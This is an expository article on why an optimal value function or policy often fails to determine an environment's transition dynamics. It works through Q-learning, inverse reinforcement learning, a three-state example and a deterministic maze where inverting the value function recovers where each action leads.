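# Non-identifiability of environment dynamics from an optimal value function or policy

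## Markov decision processes, optimal values and what it means to identify the dynamics

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. The dynamics of its environment are the probabilities that each action leads to each next situation. An agent can learn the best possible behaviour, and exact figures for how good each action is, without storing those probabilities. Someone may later try to infer the dynamics from the behaviour or the figures, but often several sets of probabilities fit equally well. The dynamics are then non-identifiable from that data.

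*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem with two better-known ones. Planning uses the dynamics and a goal to produce a policy, which is a rule for acting. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from the dynamics and a policy. The problem here is to infer the dynamics from the goal and either the policy or the values behind it.

### States, rewards and optimal values

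A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. For a warehouse robot, the state could be its position and the actions could be driving forward, turning and waiting. When the robot takes action a in state s, the environment moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). These probabilities make up the transition kernel, P. The part of the kernel for one state and one action is a row. The row for driving forward at the end of aisle 3 might put 0.9 on the next position and 0.1 on staying put, because the wheels sometimes slip. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

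The reward r(s,a) is what the agent receives for taking action a in state s. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t in the total, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Some papers let the reward depend on the state alone, r(s), or on the next state as well, r(s,a,s'). For a single fixed kernel, averaging r(s,a,s') over the next states gives an r(s,a) with the same values. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two rewards are equivalent only relative to that kernel, so the form of the reward matters when the kernel is unknown.

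The optimal value V*(s) is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards obtainable from state s. The optimal Q-value Q*(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action a once in s and acting optimally afterwards. V*(s) is therefore the maximum of Q*(s,a) over the available actions, and an optimal policy picks a maximizing action in every state. Because actions can tie, an MDP may have several optimal policies, but it has only one Q*.

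For any policy π, the values V^π and Q^π are defined in the same way, with π replacing optimal behaviour. The advantage, A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), measures how much better or worse it is to take action a once in state s and then follow π than to follow π from the start. If π is optimal, no action has a positive advantage.

The Bellman optimality equation ties all this to the kernel:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V*(s')

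The sum runs over all next states s'. Taking action a in state s earns r(s,a) immediately and moves the agent to s' with probability P(s'|s,a). V*(s') is the highest expected return the agent can get from s', and γ discounts it by one step. Since V*(s') is itself a maximum of Q-values, Q* appears on both sides of the equation, but there is still exactly one solution. If we put two different guesses for V* into the right-hand side and maximise over actions, the largest gap between the results is at most γ times the largest gap between the guesses, so repeating the step shrinks the gap towards zero.

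The kernel, the reward and the discount factor together determine Q*. Inferring the kernel from Q* is harder, because each row of the kernel enters the equation only through one number, the average of V* over the next states.

### An agent that never stores the kernel

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates Q* without knowing the transition probabilities or the expected rewards in advance. The agent keeps a look-up table with one entry, Q(s,a), for each state and action. After taking a in s, receiving a reward r and observing the next state s', it changes a single entry:

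Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s',a')]

The maximum is over the actions a' available in s', and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the robot's entry for driving forward at the end of aisle 3 is 2.0, the reward is 1, and the best entry at the position where it arrives is 5.0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the bracket is 1 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.5, and the new entry is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 2.35. The robot keeps only the 2.35. Its new position affected the update only through the value 5.0, so any other position with a best entry of 5.0 would have produced the same table.

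A general transition kernel takes considerably more storage than a Q-table, even in small environments. Richens and colleagues ran experiments in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. A Q-table for it has 100 entries, while a general kernel has 100 rows with 19 free probabilities each, or 1,900 numbers.

The agent can still reach the optimum. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink, but not so fast that learning stalls.

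Watkins and Dayan's proof does involve a kernel, but they construct it themselves. They represent each step of the agent's experience as a card and stack the cards with the newest on top. To simulate action a in state s, they search down the stack for a card with that state and action, then flip a coin that lands heads with probability equal to that step's learning rate. On heads, they take the reward and next state from the card and continue with only the cards beneath it. On tails, they keep searching. If they reach the bottom, the process ends and gives a final reward equal to the table's initial entry for that state and action. The agent's current table holds exactly the optimal Q-values of this artificial process, and as the stack grows, the process's transition probabilities approach the true ones. However, the stack exists only in the proof, and the Q-learner doesn't store its past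 experience.

An agent that stores its past transitions is less clearly model-free. Watkins and Dayan observe that replaying old experience without limit amounts to computing the optimal actions for the sampled environment, as a method with an explicit model does, and they describe a continuum between the two approaches. Many later value-based agents store past transitions, and Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, describes this store as a primitive dynamics model, a look-up table of what happened last time.

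An agent that learns values or a policy without learning an explicit kernel is usually called "model-free". Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the same criterion to distinguish model-free from model-based learning, but also notes that "world model" has no settled meaning and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

Model-free agents matter to an old dispute about whether competent behaviour requires a model of the environment. According to Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), the classic statement that it does, whatever controls a system well must in some sense be a model of it. "Intelligence without representation" (1991), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, took the opposite side, proposing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need explicit representations of it. Q-learning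 supports Brooks's side because it has a proof of optimality and stores no transition kernel. The good regulator theorem is also weaker than its reputation. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy, which then counts as the "model". Using a different argument, they still defend a version of the claim that competent behaviour requires a model, for agents that can pursue many goals.

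Q-learning shows only that an agent can behave optimally in one task without storing a transition kernel. Its table of Q-values can still contain information about the kernel, because the entries came from experience with particular dynamics and the Bellman equation constrains which dynamics could have produced them.

### Identifiability as a question about a map

Skalse and Abate give a scheme for stating precisely how much information is left. They use it for unknown rewards, as does the earlier *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), but it works equally well for unknown kernels. Let F be the map that takes a kernel P to the data an observer would see if P were the true dynamics. F(P) might be the table of Q* for a known reward, or an optimal policy. Given observed data d, the candidates are all the kernels P' for which F(P') = d. The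 kernel is identifiable from d if there is exactly one candidate.

This definition assumes that the observer has perfect data of the stated kind, without noise or sampling error. If two kernels yield the same data, more data of that kind cannot distinguish them.

The scheme also lets us rank some kinds of data. If an observer can compute one kind from another, the computed kind cannot distinguish more kernels than the original. V* is the maximum of Q* over actions, and the optimal actions are the ones that attain it, so Q* is at least as informative about the kernel as either. The remaining ambiguity does not matter to someone who only wants to act well in the same task, because any candidate kernel with the right optimal actions will do. This is the idea behind the literature on value-equivalent models.

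Everything turns on what the observer has. Suppose that an observer has the exact table of Q* and the discount factor, but not the reward. The observer can then infer nothing whatever about the kernel. Choose any kernel P' and define a reward to go with it:

r'(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ P'(s'|s,a) V*(s')

The Bellman equation now holds by construction, so the table is optimal for P' too. With γ = 0.9 and Q*(s,a) = 9, the action might give a reward of 0 and always lead to a state with value 10, or it might give a reward of 9 and lead to a state with value 0. Ruling out either possibility requires knowing the reward.

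An observer's information can vary in several ways besides the reward. It may include the numerical Q-values, V* alone, the complete set of optimal actions in each state, or just one optimal policy. It may come from one task or from many tasks in the same environment. The observer may also know something about the kernel beforehand, for instance that it is deterministic, so each action in each state leads to a single next state. Adamczyk starts from a value function and a known reward. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, use the values of agents trained on one or more goals, while Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, uses only the optimal actions.

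| Work | What the observer has | Tasks | Assumptions about the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczyk | Q-values, reward, discount factor | One, with more as an aid | Deterministic |
| Letcher and colleagues | Q-values, policies, rewards, discount factor | One or more goals | Deterministic or random, depending on the result |
| Batra | All optimal actions, rewards, discount factor | Every reward in a chosen class | Finitely many states and actions |
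| Richens and colleagues | The policy's choices for each goal | Many goals built from sub-goals | Finite, unchanging, every state reachable from every other |

These settings cannot all be ranked by how much information they provide. Batra notes that Letcher and colleagues have numerically richer data for a finite collection of rewards, while Batra's own data are poorer for each reward but cover every reward in a large class. The standard of success also varies. Adamczyk calls a model identifiable when the observer can recover the next state for every state and action, while Richens and colleagues accept an approximate kernel if they can bound the error in each probability. A result from one setting therefore does not automatically carry over to another, even when both papers describe their results as recovering a world model.

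### What an observer can infer and what the agent represents

The dynamics are identifiable if an observer with certain data and assumptions can determine them. Whether the agent represents the dynamics, or uses them to choose actions, is a separate question that depends on the agent's inner workings. The two questions are easy to confuse, particularly when the observer's data are the agent's own values.

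Two agents in the same MDP can have identical tables of Q* that they obtained in different ways. One learned its table by Q-learning, while the other has the full kernel in memory and used it to solve the Bellman equation. An observer who sees only the tables gets the same data from both agents and must infer the same set of candidate kernels. The size of that set therefore doesn't show whether an agent uses a model. The second agent has a definite model even if the set is large, and the first doesn't consult one even if the set has a single member. In the latter case, the observer reconstructed the kernel using a reward function and a discount factor that are not in the table.

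Richens and colleagues claim that a sufficiently capable agent's policy encodes a model of the environment. They do not claim that the agent plans with that model, and they decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows. Conversely, they note that an agent can learn a good model but plan so badly with it that their method may fail to recover the model from its behaviour.

Letcher and colleagues use slightly stronger language, suggesting that a kernel that satisfies the Bellman equation for an agent's Q-values is "one possible" subjective belief of the agent about its environment. The qualification is needed because, when many kernels satisfy the equation, the Q-values do not determine which one is the agent's own. Referring to "the agent's belief" assumes that there is a fact about which one it is, even though the Q-values do not determine it.

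The recovered kernel may also be wrong. If the Q-values are exact, the true kernel is always among the candidates. But trained agents usually have approximate values, and the kernel that fits these may differ from the true one, or no kernel may fit them. The mismatch could come from a mistaken model inside the agent, but it could equally come from unfinished training in an agent that has no model. Telling these apart takes other evidence, such as the internal activations of the agent's network or its behaviour after the rewards or transitions change.

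## A three-state environment: the transition probabilities that optimal Q-values leave open

Two environments with different transition probabilities can have the same optimal Q-values. This example has three states, A, B and C, two actions, x and y, and a discount factor of 1/2. In A, both actions give a reward of 2 and return the agent to A. In C, both give a reward of 0 and return it to C. The agent's choice matters only in B, where y gives a reward of 1.5 and leads to C, while x gives a reward of 1. In model 1, x keeps the agent in B, while in model 2 it moves the agent to A or C with probability 1/2 each.

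An agent that always chose x could soon tell the two models apart. Under model 1, it would stay in B forever and collect a reward of 1 at every step. Under model 2, it would leave B immediately and spend the rest of its time in either the best state or the worst.

### The same Q-values in both models

State A gives a reward of 2 at every step, so V*(A) = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4. State C never gives a reward, so V*(C) = 0. Choosing y in B gives a reward of 1.5 and nothing afterwards, so Q*(B,y) = 1.5 in both models.

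Under model 1, choosing x forever from B earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. This is more than 1.5, so V*(B) = 2 and Q*(B,x) = 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. Under model 2, x leads to a state worth 4 or a state worth 0 with equal probability. The average is again 2, so Q*(B,x) is again 1 + ½ × 2 = 2. Both models therefore have this table:

| State | Q* of x | Q* of y | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
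| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many other models have the same Q*. The row for x in B lists the probabilities of moving to A, B and C, in that order. Every row of the form (t, 1 − 2t, t), with t between 0 and 1/2, gives an average next value of 4t + 2(1 − 2t) = 2, and so leaves Q* unchanged. Model 1 has t = 0 and model 2 has t = 1/2. At t = 1/3, x leads to all three states with equal probability.

No other row for x gives the required average. A's value is 2 above that average and C's is 2 below it, so A and C must have equal probability. B's value equals the average, so B can have whatever probability remains.

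More training would not help tell these models apart, because a Q-learner that restarts often enough to keep visiting B converges to the same table in all of them.

### When the reward is unknown

As the previous section showed, an observer who does not know the reward cannot rule out any kernel, because every kernel P reproduces Q* when paired with the reward r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V*(s'). For example, the table above fits both an environment where every action in every state leads to C and one where every action leads to A. In the first, the next state's value is always 0, so the rewards must equal the Q-values: 4 in A, 2 and 1.5 in B, and 0 in C. In the second, the next state's value is always 4, or 2 after discounting, so each reward must be 2 lower than the Q-value: 2 in A, 0 and −0.5 in B, and −2 in C.

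A transition kernel for n states and m actions has nm(n − 1) free dimensions, the count that Letcher and colleagues use. The example has 12, because each of its six rows has two free probabilities. Knowing the six Q-values does not reduce this number, because the equation for each Q-value contains a separate unknown reward.

Even rough knowledge of the reward, however, narrows the possible transition probabilities. Suppose the observer knows only that all rewards lie between 0 and 2. An agent in A can then achieve A's value of 4 only by receiving a reward of 2 immediately and moving to a state whose value is also 4, so both actions in A must lead back to A. By the same reasoning, both actions in C must give a reward of 0 and lead back to C, so only the transition probabilities from B remain open.

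**Rewards that depend only on the state.** The observer may instead know that the reward is the same for every action in a state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides by Oh, shows that the reward then cancels when actions are compared, so an optimal policy chooses the action with the highest expected next value. Q-values also determine how much the expected next values differ, because the difference in Q* between two actions in the same state must equal γ times the difference in their expected next values.

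In B, the Q-values differ by 0.5, so the expected next-state value must be 1 higher under x than under y. In one kernel that satisfies this, x stays in B, which has value 2, while y leads to A with probability 1/4 and to C with probability 3/4, for an expected value of 1. The reward in B is then 1. In another, x leads to A, while y leads to A with probability 3/4 and to C with probability 1/4, and the reward in B is 0. In A and C, the two actions tie, so they must have the same expected next-state value.

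The kernel is now constrained, but only weakly. The m equations for a state share one unknown reward, so each state puts m − 1 conditions on the kernel. The three-state example has 3 conditions on a kernel with 12 dimensions. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 300 conditions on a kernel with 39,600 dimensions.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can also rule out the true model. In models 1 and 2, y's reward is 0.5 higher than x's, so the expected next value of x exceeds that of y by 2, not by the 1 that the assumption requires. An observer who wrongly made the assumption would therefore reject both models and could not detect the mistake from this table. The mistake would be detectable if two Q-values in one state differed by more than 2, because no kernel can make two expected next values differ by more than the range of V*, which is 4 here.

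### The reverse problem: a known kernel and an unknown reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is the unknown. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Skalse and Abate note that the reward in this setting depends only on the state. Ng and Russell called the main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal. A constant reward is the extreme case, because it makes every policy optimal. They proposed preferring rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This is a sensible way to choose among the candidates, but the chosen reward may not be the agent's own.

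An observer who knows both Q* and the kernel can recover any reward of the form r(s,a) by subtraction, because everything on the right-hand side of the formula for the reward is known. When the reward is unknown, the Q* table gives no information about the kernel. The two cases differ because each row has one equation, which is enough to determine one reward but not n − 1 free probabilities.

The parallel with the kernel is closer when the reward may depend on the next state. Each row then has n unknown rewards, and Q* determines only their average under the kernel. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* calls a change that preserves this average "S'-redistribution", and proves that Q* determines the reward up to exactly these changes. In model 2, for example, x could give a reward of 1 wherever it leads, or 2 on reaching A and 0 on reaching C.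 The reward for staying in B could be any number, because that transition has probability 0.

An observer who sees only the policy faces a further ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that certain additions to the reward, known as potential shaping, never change which policies are optimal. Given any function Φ that assigns each state a number, called its potential, the addition is γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for a move from s to s'. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every Q-value in state s therefore falls by Φ(s), and the comparison between actions stays the same.

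Suppose we shape the reward with Φ = V*, so that the potentials of A, B and C are 4, 2 and 0. In B, action x now gives a reward of 1 for moving to A, 0 for staying and −1 for moving to C, and its expected reward is 0 in both models. Action y gives −0.5, and all actions in A and C give 0. The optimal value of every state is now 0, and an agent that considered only the next reward would still act optimally. Someone who watched only the agent's choices could not tell whether it was planning ahead under the original reward or seeking immediate reward under the shaped one.

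According to Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that receives no shaping rewards but has the potential added to its initial Q-values.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change that preserves the optimal policy in every environment. In any one environment, many other changes also preserve it. Under model 1, y's reward could drop from 1.5 to −100 and x would remain the best action in B. But if y led to A instead of C, y would be the best action under the original reward, with a Q-value of 3.5, and would not be under the altered reward.

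**How much a policy leaves open.** Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the full set of rewards for a fixed kernel and an agent that randomises. Their agent receives a bonus for unpredictability, with a weight λ, and consequently chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q and the value function both include the bonus. Given the agent's policy π, pick any function v of the state. The reward

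r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s')

then makes π optimal and v its value function. The first two terms add up to the Q-value, so this is the earlier formula for the reward with different things held fixed. Earlier the values were known and the kernel was arbitrary, while here the kernel is known and the values are arbitrary.

With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The reward therefore has 100 free dimensions, one for each state. Cao and colleagues also show that if two agents have the same reward but sufficiently different transition kernels or discount factors, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant.

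All of these results take the kernel as given. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) explicitly treats the kernel as part of the behavioural model, the assumed rule that turns a reward into a policy. Inverting that rule with the wrong kernel gives the wrong reward. In the three-state environment, an observer who knew Q* but believed that y leads to A would calculate a reward of −0.5 for y instead of 1.5.

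The ambiguity in the reward is often harmless as long as the environment stays the same. To explain why it matters when the environment changes, Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will predict badly. Predicting behaviour in a changed environment requires knowing the rewards behind it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows how severe the problem can be when someone infers a next-state-dependent reward from Q-values in one environment and uses it in another. For every row that differs between the two, the inferred reward could have any average in the second environment. For example, an observer who inferred rewards under model 2 could have assigned a reward of 100 to staying in B without contradicting the data. Under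 model 1, x would then yield a reward of 100 at every step.

### When the reward is known

Suppose now that the observer knows the reward and wants the kernel. The Bellman equation for each row can be rearranged so that everything known is on the right:

Σ P(s'|s,a) V*(s') = (Q*(s,a) − r(s,a)) / γ

The right-hand side is the expected next value that the row must give. For x in B, it is (2 − 1) / ½ = 2. The row's n probabilities must sum to 1 and give this expected value. These two linear conditions normally leave n − 2 free dimensions.

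With three states, every possible row is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for moving to A, B or C with certainty. The rows that satisfy the equation for x lie on a straight line from corner B, which is model 1, to the midpoint of the side between A and C, which is model 2. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional figure and the line becomes a slice through it.

If the states have different values, there must be at least three of them for optimal Q-values to leave the transition probabilities open. With only two, the average value of the next state determines the probabilities. If one state is worth 10, the other is worth 0 and the average is 7, the probability of the first must be 0.7. Letcher and colleagues note that a single goal can be expected to leave many transition kernels with the same average, then use a similar two-outcome calculation to explain how averages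 can still determine a distribution.

The gap between unknowns and equations grows quickly with the number of states. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the kernel has 400 rows with 99 free probabilities each, or 39,600 unknowns. With the reward known, the Q-table supplies 400 equations. Even if every equation removes a dimension, 39,200 remain. By comparison, the reward has 100 free dimensions when the observer has only a randomised policy and the kernel.

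A method that searches for a kernel will still return one. Letcher and colleagues' P-learning adjusts a guessed kernel until it satisfies the Bellman equation. When many kernels do, its tabular version converges to the one closest to the initial guess. If the initial guess for x in B gave all three states equal probability, that row would already satisfy the equation, so P-learning would leave it unchanged, even though it matches neither model 1 nor model 2.

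The count of n − 2 has an exception when the required average is the maximum or minimum of V* and only one state has that value. The single equation then determines the whole row, because an average can equal the highest or lowest of several values only if all the probability is on states with that value.

In the three-state example, this happens in five of the six rows:

| Row | Required average of V* | Rows that fit |
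|---|---|---|
| A, x and A, y | (4 − 2) / ½ = 4, the maximum | Always to A |
| B, x | (2 − 1) / ½ = 2 | (t, 1 − 2t, t) |
| B, y | (1.5 − 1.5) / ½ = 0, the minimum | Always to C |
| C, x and C, y | (0 − 0) / ½ = 0, the minimum | Always to C |

The Q-values therefore leave open only where x leads from B. They already imply that every other transition is deterministic, so the observer does not need to assume it. Assuming that x is also deterministic in B would settle the remaining row, because x would then have to lead back to B, the only state with value 2. The same assumption can also work in larger deterministic environments.

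The exception is weaker when states have the same value. If a fourth state, D, were also worth 4, the equation would imply that actions in A lead to A or D, but any split of the probability between them would satisfy it.

At the opposite extreme, all states have the same value. Every possible row of transition probabilities then gives the same average next-state value, so the equations don't constrain the transitions, even though the reward is known. Potential shaping with Φ = V* produces this situation. After shaping, every state has value 0, and the average rewards in B are 0 for x and −0.5 for y. These are also the Q-values, wherever the actions lead, so an observer who knows only the average rewards can't rule out any transition kernel.

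However, an observer who knows the shaped payoff for each destination can infer more. Action x pays 1 for reaching A, 0 for staying in B and −1 for reaching C. Its Q-value is now 0, so A and C must have equal probability, which gives the original set of rows again. Averaging the shaped payoffs over the next states, rather than shaping itself, removed the information about the kernel, because the average already depends on the probabilities that the observer is trying to infer.

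Using two discount factors usually fails to determine an unknown kernel in this example, although it can nearly determine an unknown reward. For any discount factor γ from 1/3 up to 1, the optimal values in both models are 2/(1 − γ) in A, 1/(1 − γ) in B and 0 in C. The value of B is halfway between the other two, so both models and all mixtures of them have the same Q-values. Below 1/3, the immediate 1.5 from y is worth more than a steady 1 from x, and the two models' Q-values differ. With a discount factor of 0.2, Q*(B,x) is 1.3 in model 1 and 1.25 in model 2.

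### When the reward in A changes

An agent that only faces the original task does equally well with any of these models, because x is the best action in B under all of them. But if the reward in A changes from 2 to −2, the value of A becomes −4, and the best action differs between the two models.

Under model 1, x never leads to A, so in B it is still worth 2 and remains better than y. Under model 2, x leads half the time to A, which is worth −4, so Q*(B,x) falls to 1 + ½ × (½ × −4 + ½ × 0) = 0. The best action in B is now y, which is still worth 1.5.

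| Reward in A | Q* of x, model 1 | Q* of x, model 2 | Q* of y | Best action in model 1 | Best action in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | x | x |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 | x | x |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | x | y |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | x | y |

Moving the reward in A away from 2 immediately changes the Q-values, but the best action changes only once the reward drops below 1. A small change in the reward therefore can't be detected from behaviour alone.

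If the reward in A is −2, relying on the wrong model lowers the agent's average reward. An agent that relies on model 1 when model 2 is correct keeps choosing x and receives 0 on average, when it could have received 1.5. An agent that relies on model 2 when model 1 is correct receives 1.5 instead of 2.

After the change, y is the better action under model 2 and under most mixtures of the two models. If x leads to A and C with probability t each, it remains the best action only when t is at most 1/14. An observer who considered every value of t from 0 to 1/2 equally plausible would assign probability 6/7 to y being better, even though the original Q-values gave no reason to doubt x.

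The example is contrived, in that models 1 and 2 have the same Q-values only because the reward for x, 1, is exactly halfway between the rewards in A and C. A reward of 1.5 in A would distinguish them, but it would also create new ambiguities. If model 1 is correct, the values of A, B and C would then be 3, 2 and 0. The transition probabilities for x must again give an average value of 2, and every row of the form (t, 1 − 1.5t, 0.5t), with t from 0 to 2/3, does so. The new reward therefore rules out model 2, but other wrong models now fit, including one in which x leads to A with probability 2/3 and to C with probability 1/3.

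The two lines cross only at model 1's row, though, so an observer with the Q-tables for both rewards could determine x's transition probabilities exactly. This is why agents trained on several tasks in one environment can reveal more about its dynamics.

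## A deterministic maze: when a single value function reveals where each action leads

If every action has one certain result, each row of the transition kernel identifies a single next state. An observer who knows the Q-values, the reward and the discount factor can compute that state's value, (Q*(s,a) − r(s,a)) / γ, and look for states with that value. If only one state has it, the action must lead there, but if several do, the observer can't tell from the Q-values which one comes next.

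Mazes with a single goal have many such ties. Suppose any action in the goal cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while actions elsewhere give no reward. The optimal value of a cell is then γ^d, where d is the number of steps on the shortest path to the goal. Letcher and colleagues point out that the Q-values show whether an action brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of several equally distant cells it leads to.

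### A ring of four cells

A maze has four cells in a ring. Going clockwise, they are the goal G, then E, F and W, so E and W are one step from the goal and F is two steps away. The agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The optimal values are 1 at G, 0.9 at E and W, and 0.81 at F.

| Cell and action | Q* | Required value of the next cell | Cells with that value |
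|---|---|---|---|
| E, clockwise | 0.729 | 0.81 | F |
| E, anticlockwise | 0.9 | 1 | G |
| F, clockwise | 0.81 | 0.9 | E, W |
| F, anticlockwise | 0.81 | 0.9 | E, W |
| W, clockwise | 0.9 | 1 | G |
| W, anticlockwise | 0.729 | 0.81 | F |

Each equation concerns only one row, so the choice of next cell in one row does not restrict the choice in another. Multiplying the number of candidates in each row gives 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 4 deterministic kernels that fit. One is the true kernel, and one has the two actions in F swapped. In the other two, both actions in F lead to the same neighbour.

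All four kernels are equally good for reaching G because E and W are equally close to it. But an agent that used the swapped kernel to plan how to get from F to E would arrive at W instead.

The count depends on the task. If the episode continued after G and the agent received a reward of 1 each time it acted there, E and W would still tie. Each of G's two actions would also have two candidates, bringing the total to 16.

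Larger mazes have far more kernels that fit the same Q-values. In an open 5 × 5 grid with the goal in the centre, suppose the agent can move in four directions and stays put if it walks into the outer wall. There are 4 cells at distance 1 from the goal, 8 at distance 2, 8 at distance 3 and 4 at distance 4. Multiplying the numbers of candidate next cells for all 96 pairs of a non-goal cell and an action gives 2^248, or about 4.5 × 10^74 kernels. The Q-values still rule out nearly all of the roughly 10^134 deterministic kernels. A maze has no ties only if there is exactly one cell at each distance, as in a single corridor with the goal at one end.

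### Inverting the value function

Different rewards can remove the ties. Suppose a puddle in E reduces the reward for every action there by 0.05. The value of E is now −0.05 + 0.9 = 0.85, while the other values stay the same. In F, moving clockwise has a Q-value of 0.81 and moving anticlockwise has a Q-value of 0.765. Dividing by 0.9 gives 0.9 and 0.85, so the first action leads to W and the second to E. Every row now has a single candidate.

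Adamczyk describes this as inverting the value function. If no two states have the same value, V has an inverse that turns a value back into a state, and the next state is

s' = V⁻¹((Q(s,a) − r(s,a)) / γ).

The values of any policy work, optimal or not, provided that no two states have the same value, because the Bellman equation for a fixed policy has the same form as the one for optimal values.

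Trained agents rarely have exact values, so it also matters how far apart the values are. Adamczyk calls a value function δ-separable if the values of any two states differ by more than δ. If every estimated Q-value is within ε of the true one, the observer can still identify every next state as long as

ε < δ / (2/γ + 2).

Two neighbouring values can each be off by ε in opposite directions, which narrows the gap between them from δ to δ − 2ε. The required value is also uncertain by ε/γ in either direction, because the observer divides the Q-value by γ. The remaining gap, δ − 2ε, must therefore be wider than 2ε/γ. In the ring with the puddle, the closest values are 0.85 and 0.81, so the observer needs Q-values accurate to within about 0.0095.

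Adamczyk's conclusion that larger discount factors make the model easier to recover holds only if the gap δ stays the same. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the tolerance only slightly, from 0.237δ to 0.249δ. But in a maze with one goal, the gap between the values of cells at distances 1 and 2 from the goal is γ(1 − γ), which falls from 0.09 to 0.0099. The Q-values must therefore be almost nine times as accurate.

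Adamczyk tested the idea on an empty 5 × 5 grid with four actions and a discount factor of 0.99. He drew each cell's reward at random between −1 and 1. With precisely computed values, the method identified the next state for every cell and action. When the only reward is at the centre, a grid of the same size leaves about 10^74 possibilities open.

He then grouped random tasks by their smallest gap, with 20 tasks for each gap size, and solved them less and less precisely. Tasks with larger gaps tolerated larger errors, consistent with the bound. But the environment had only 25 cells. With n states, the smallest gap can be no larger than the range of values divided by n − 1, and if the values are scattered at random, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n².

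For continuous states, such as positions along a track, Adamczyk replaces the minimum gap with a minimum slope. If the values of any two states differ by more than L times the distance between them, the error in the inferred next state is less than (1 + γ)ε / (γL). Letcher and colleagues object that this condition rarely holds in practice. In fact, it can't hold on any region with two or more dimensions, because the map from values back to states would stretch distances by a factor of at most 1/L, and no such map can turn points on a line into an area. Even on a one-dimensional track, the condition fails if the goal is in the middle, because states on opposite sides of it can have the same value. The objection doesn't affect the result for finite environments, which relies only on the gap.

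When values tie, Adamczyk suggests two ways to narrow the candidates. One is to assume the agent can't jump, and so consider only states near the current one. This would help in the 5 × 5 grid, but not in the ring, where both candidates are next to F. The other is to use the values of other policies or tasks, since the true next state must be a candidate under all of them. Moving the goal from G to E would resolve both ambiguous rows in the ring, because E would have a value of 1 and W a value of 0.81. Changing only the discount factor would not, because two cells at the same distance from the goal have the same value under any γ.

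### Almost every reward breaks the ties

Adamczyk assumes separable values and leaves open which environments have them, remarking that this problem seems difficult in itself. Letcher and colleagues partly answer the question by proving that, in any finite deterministic environment and for any fixed policy, the Q-values for almost every single reward function determine the kernel. Here "almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all reward functions.

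In an environment with 68 states and a reward that depends only on the state, a reward function is a point with 68 coordinates. For a fixed policy, the values are an invertible linear function of the rewards, so the reward functions that give two particular states the same value form a flat, 67-dimensional slice of the space, which has no volume. The slices for all 2,278 pairs of states together still have no volume.

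An earlier lemma gives the same conclusion for optimal values. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proved that any two different probability distributions over states have different expected optimal values under almost every reward. A distribution can put all its probability on one state, so any two states have different optimal values under almost every reward.

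Turner's lemma also holds in random environments, but it is much less useful there. In a deterministic environment, each row has only n − 1 alternatives, and a typical reward distinguishes it from all of them at once. A random row has infinitely many alternatives, so although almost every reward rules out any particular one, others with the same average will usually remain under any given reward, as in the three-state environment.

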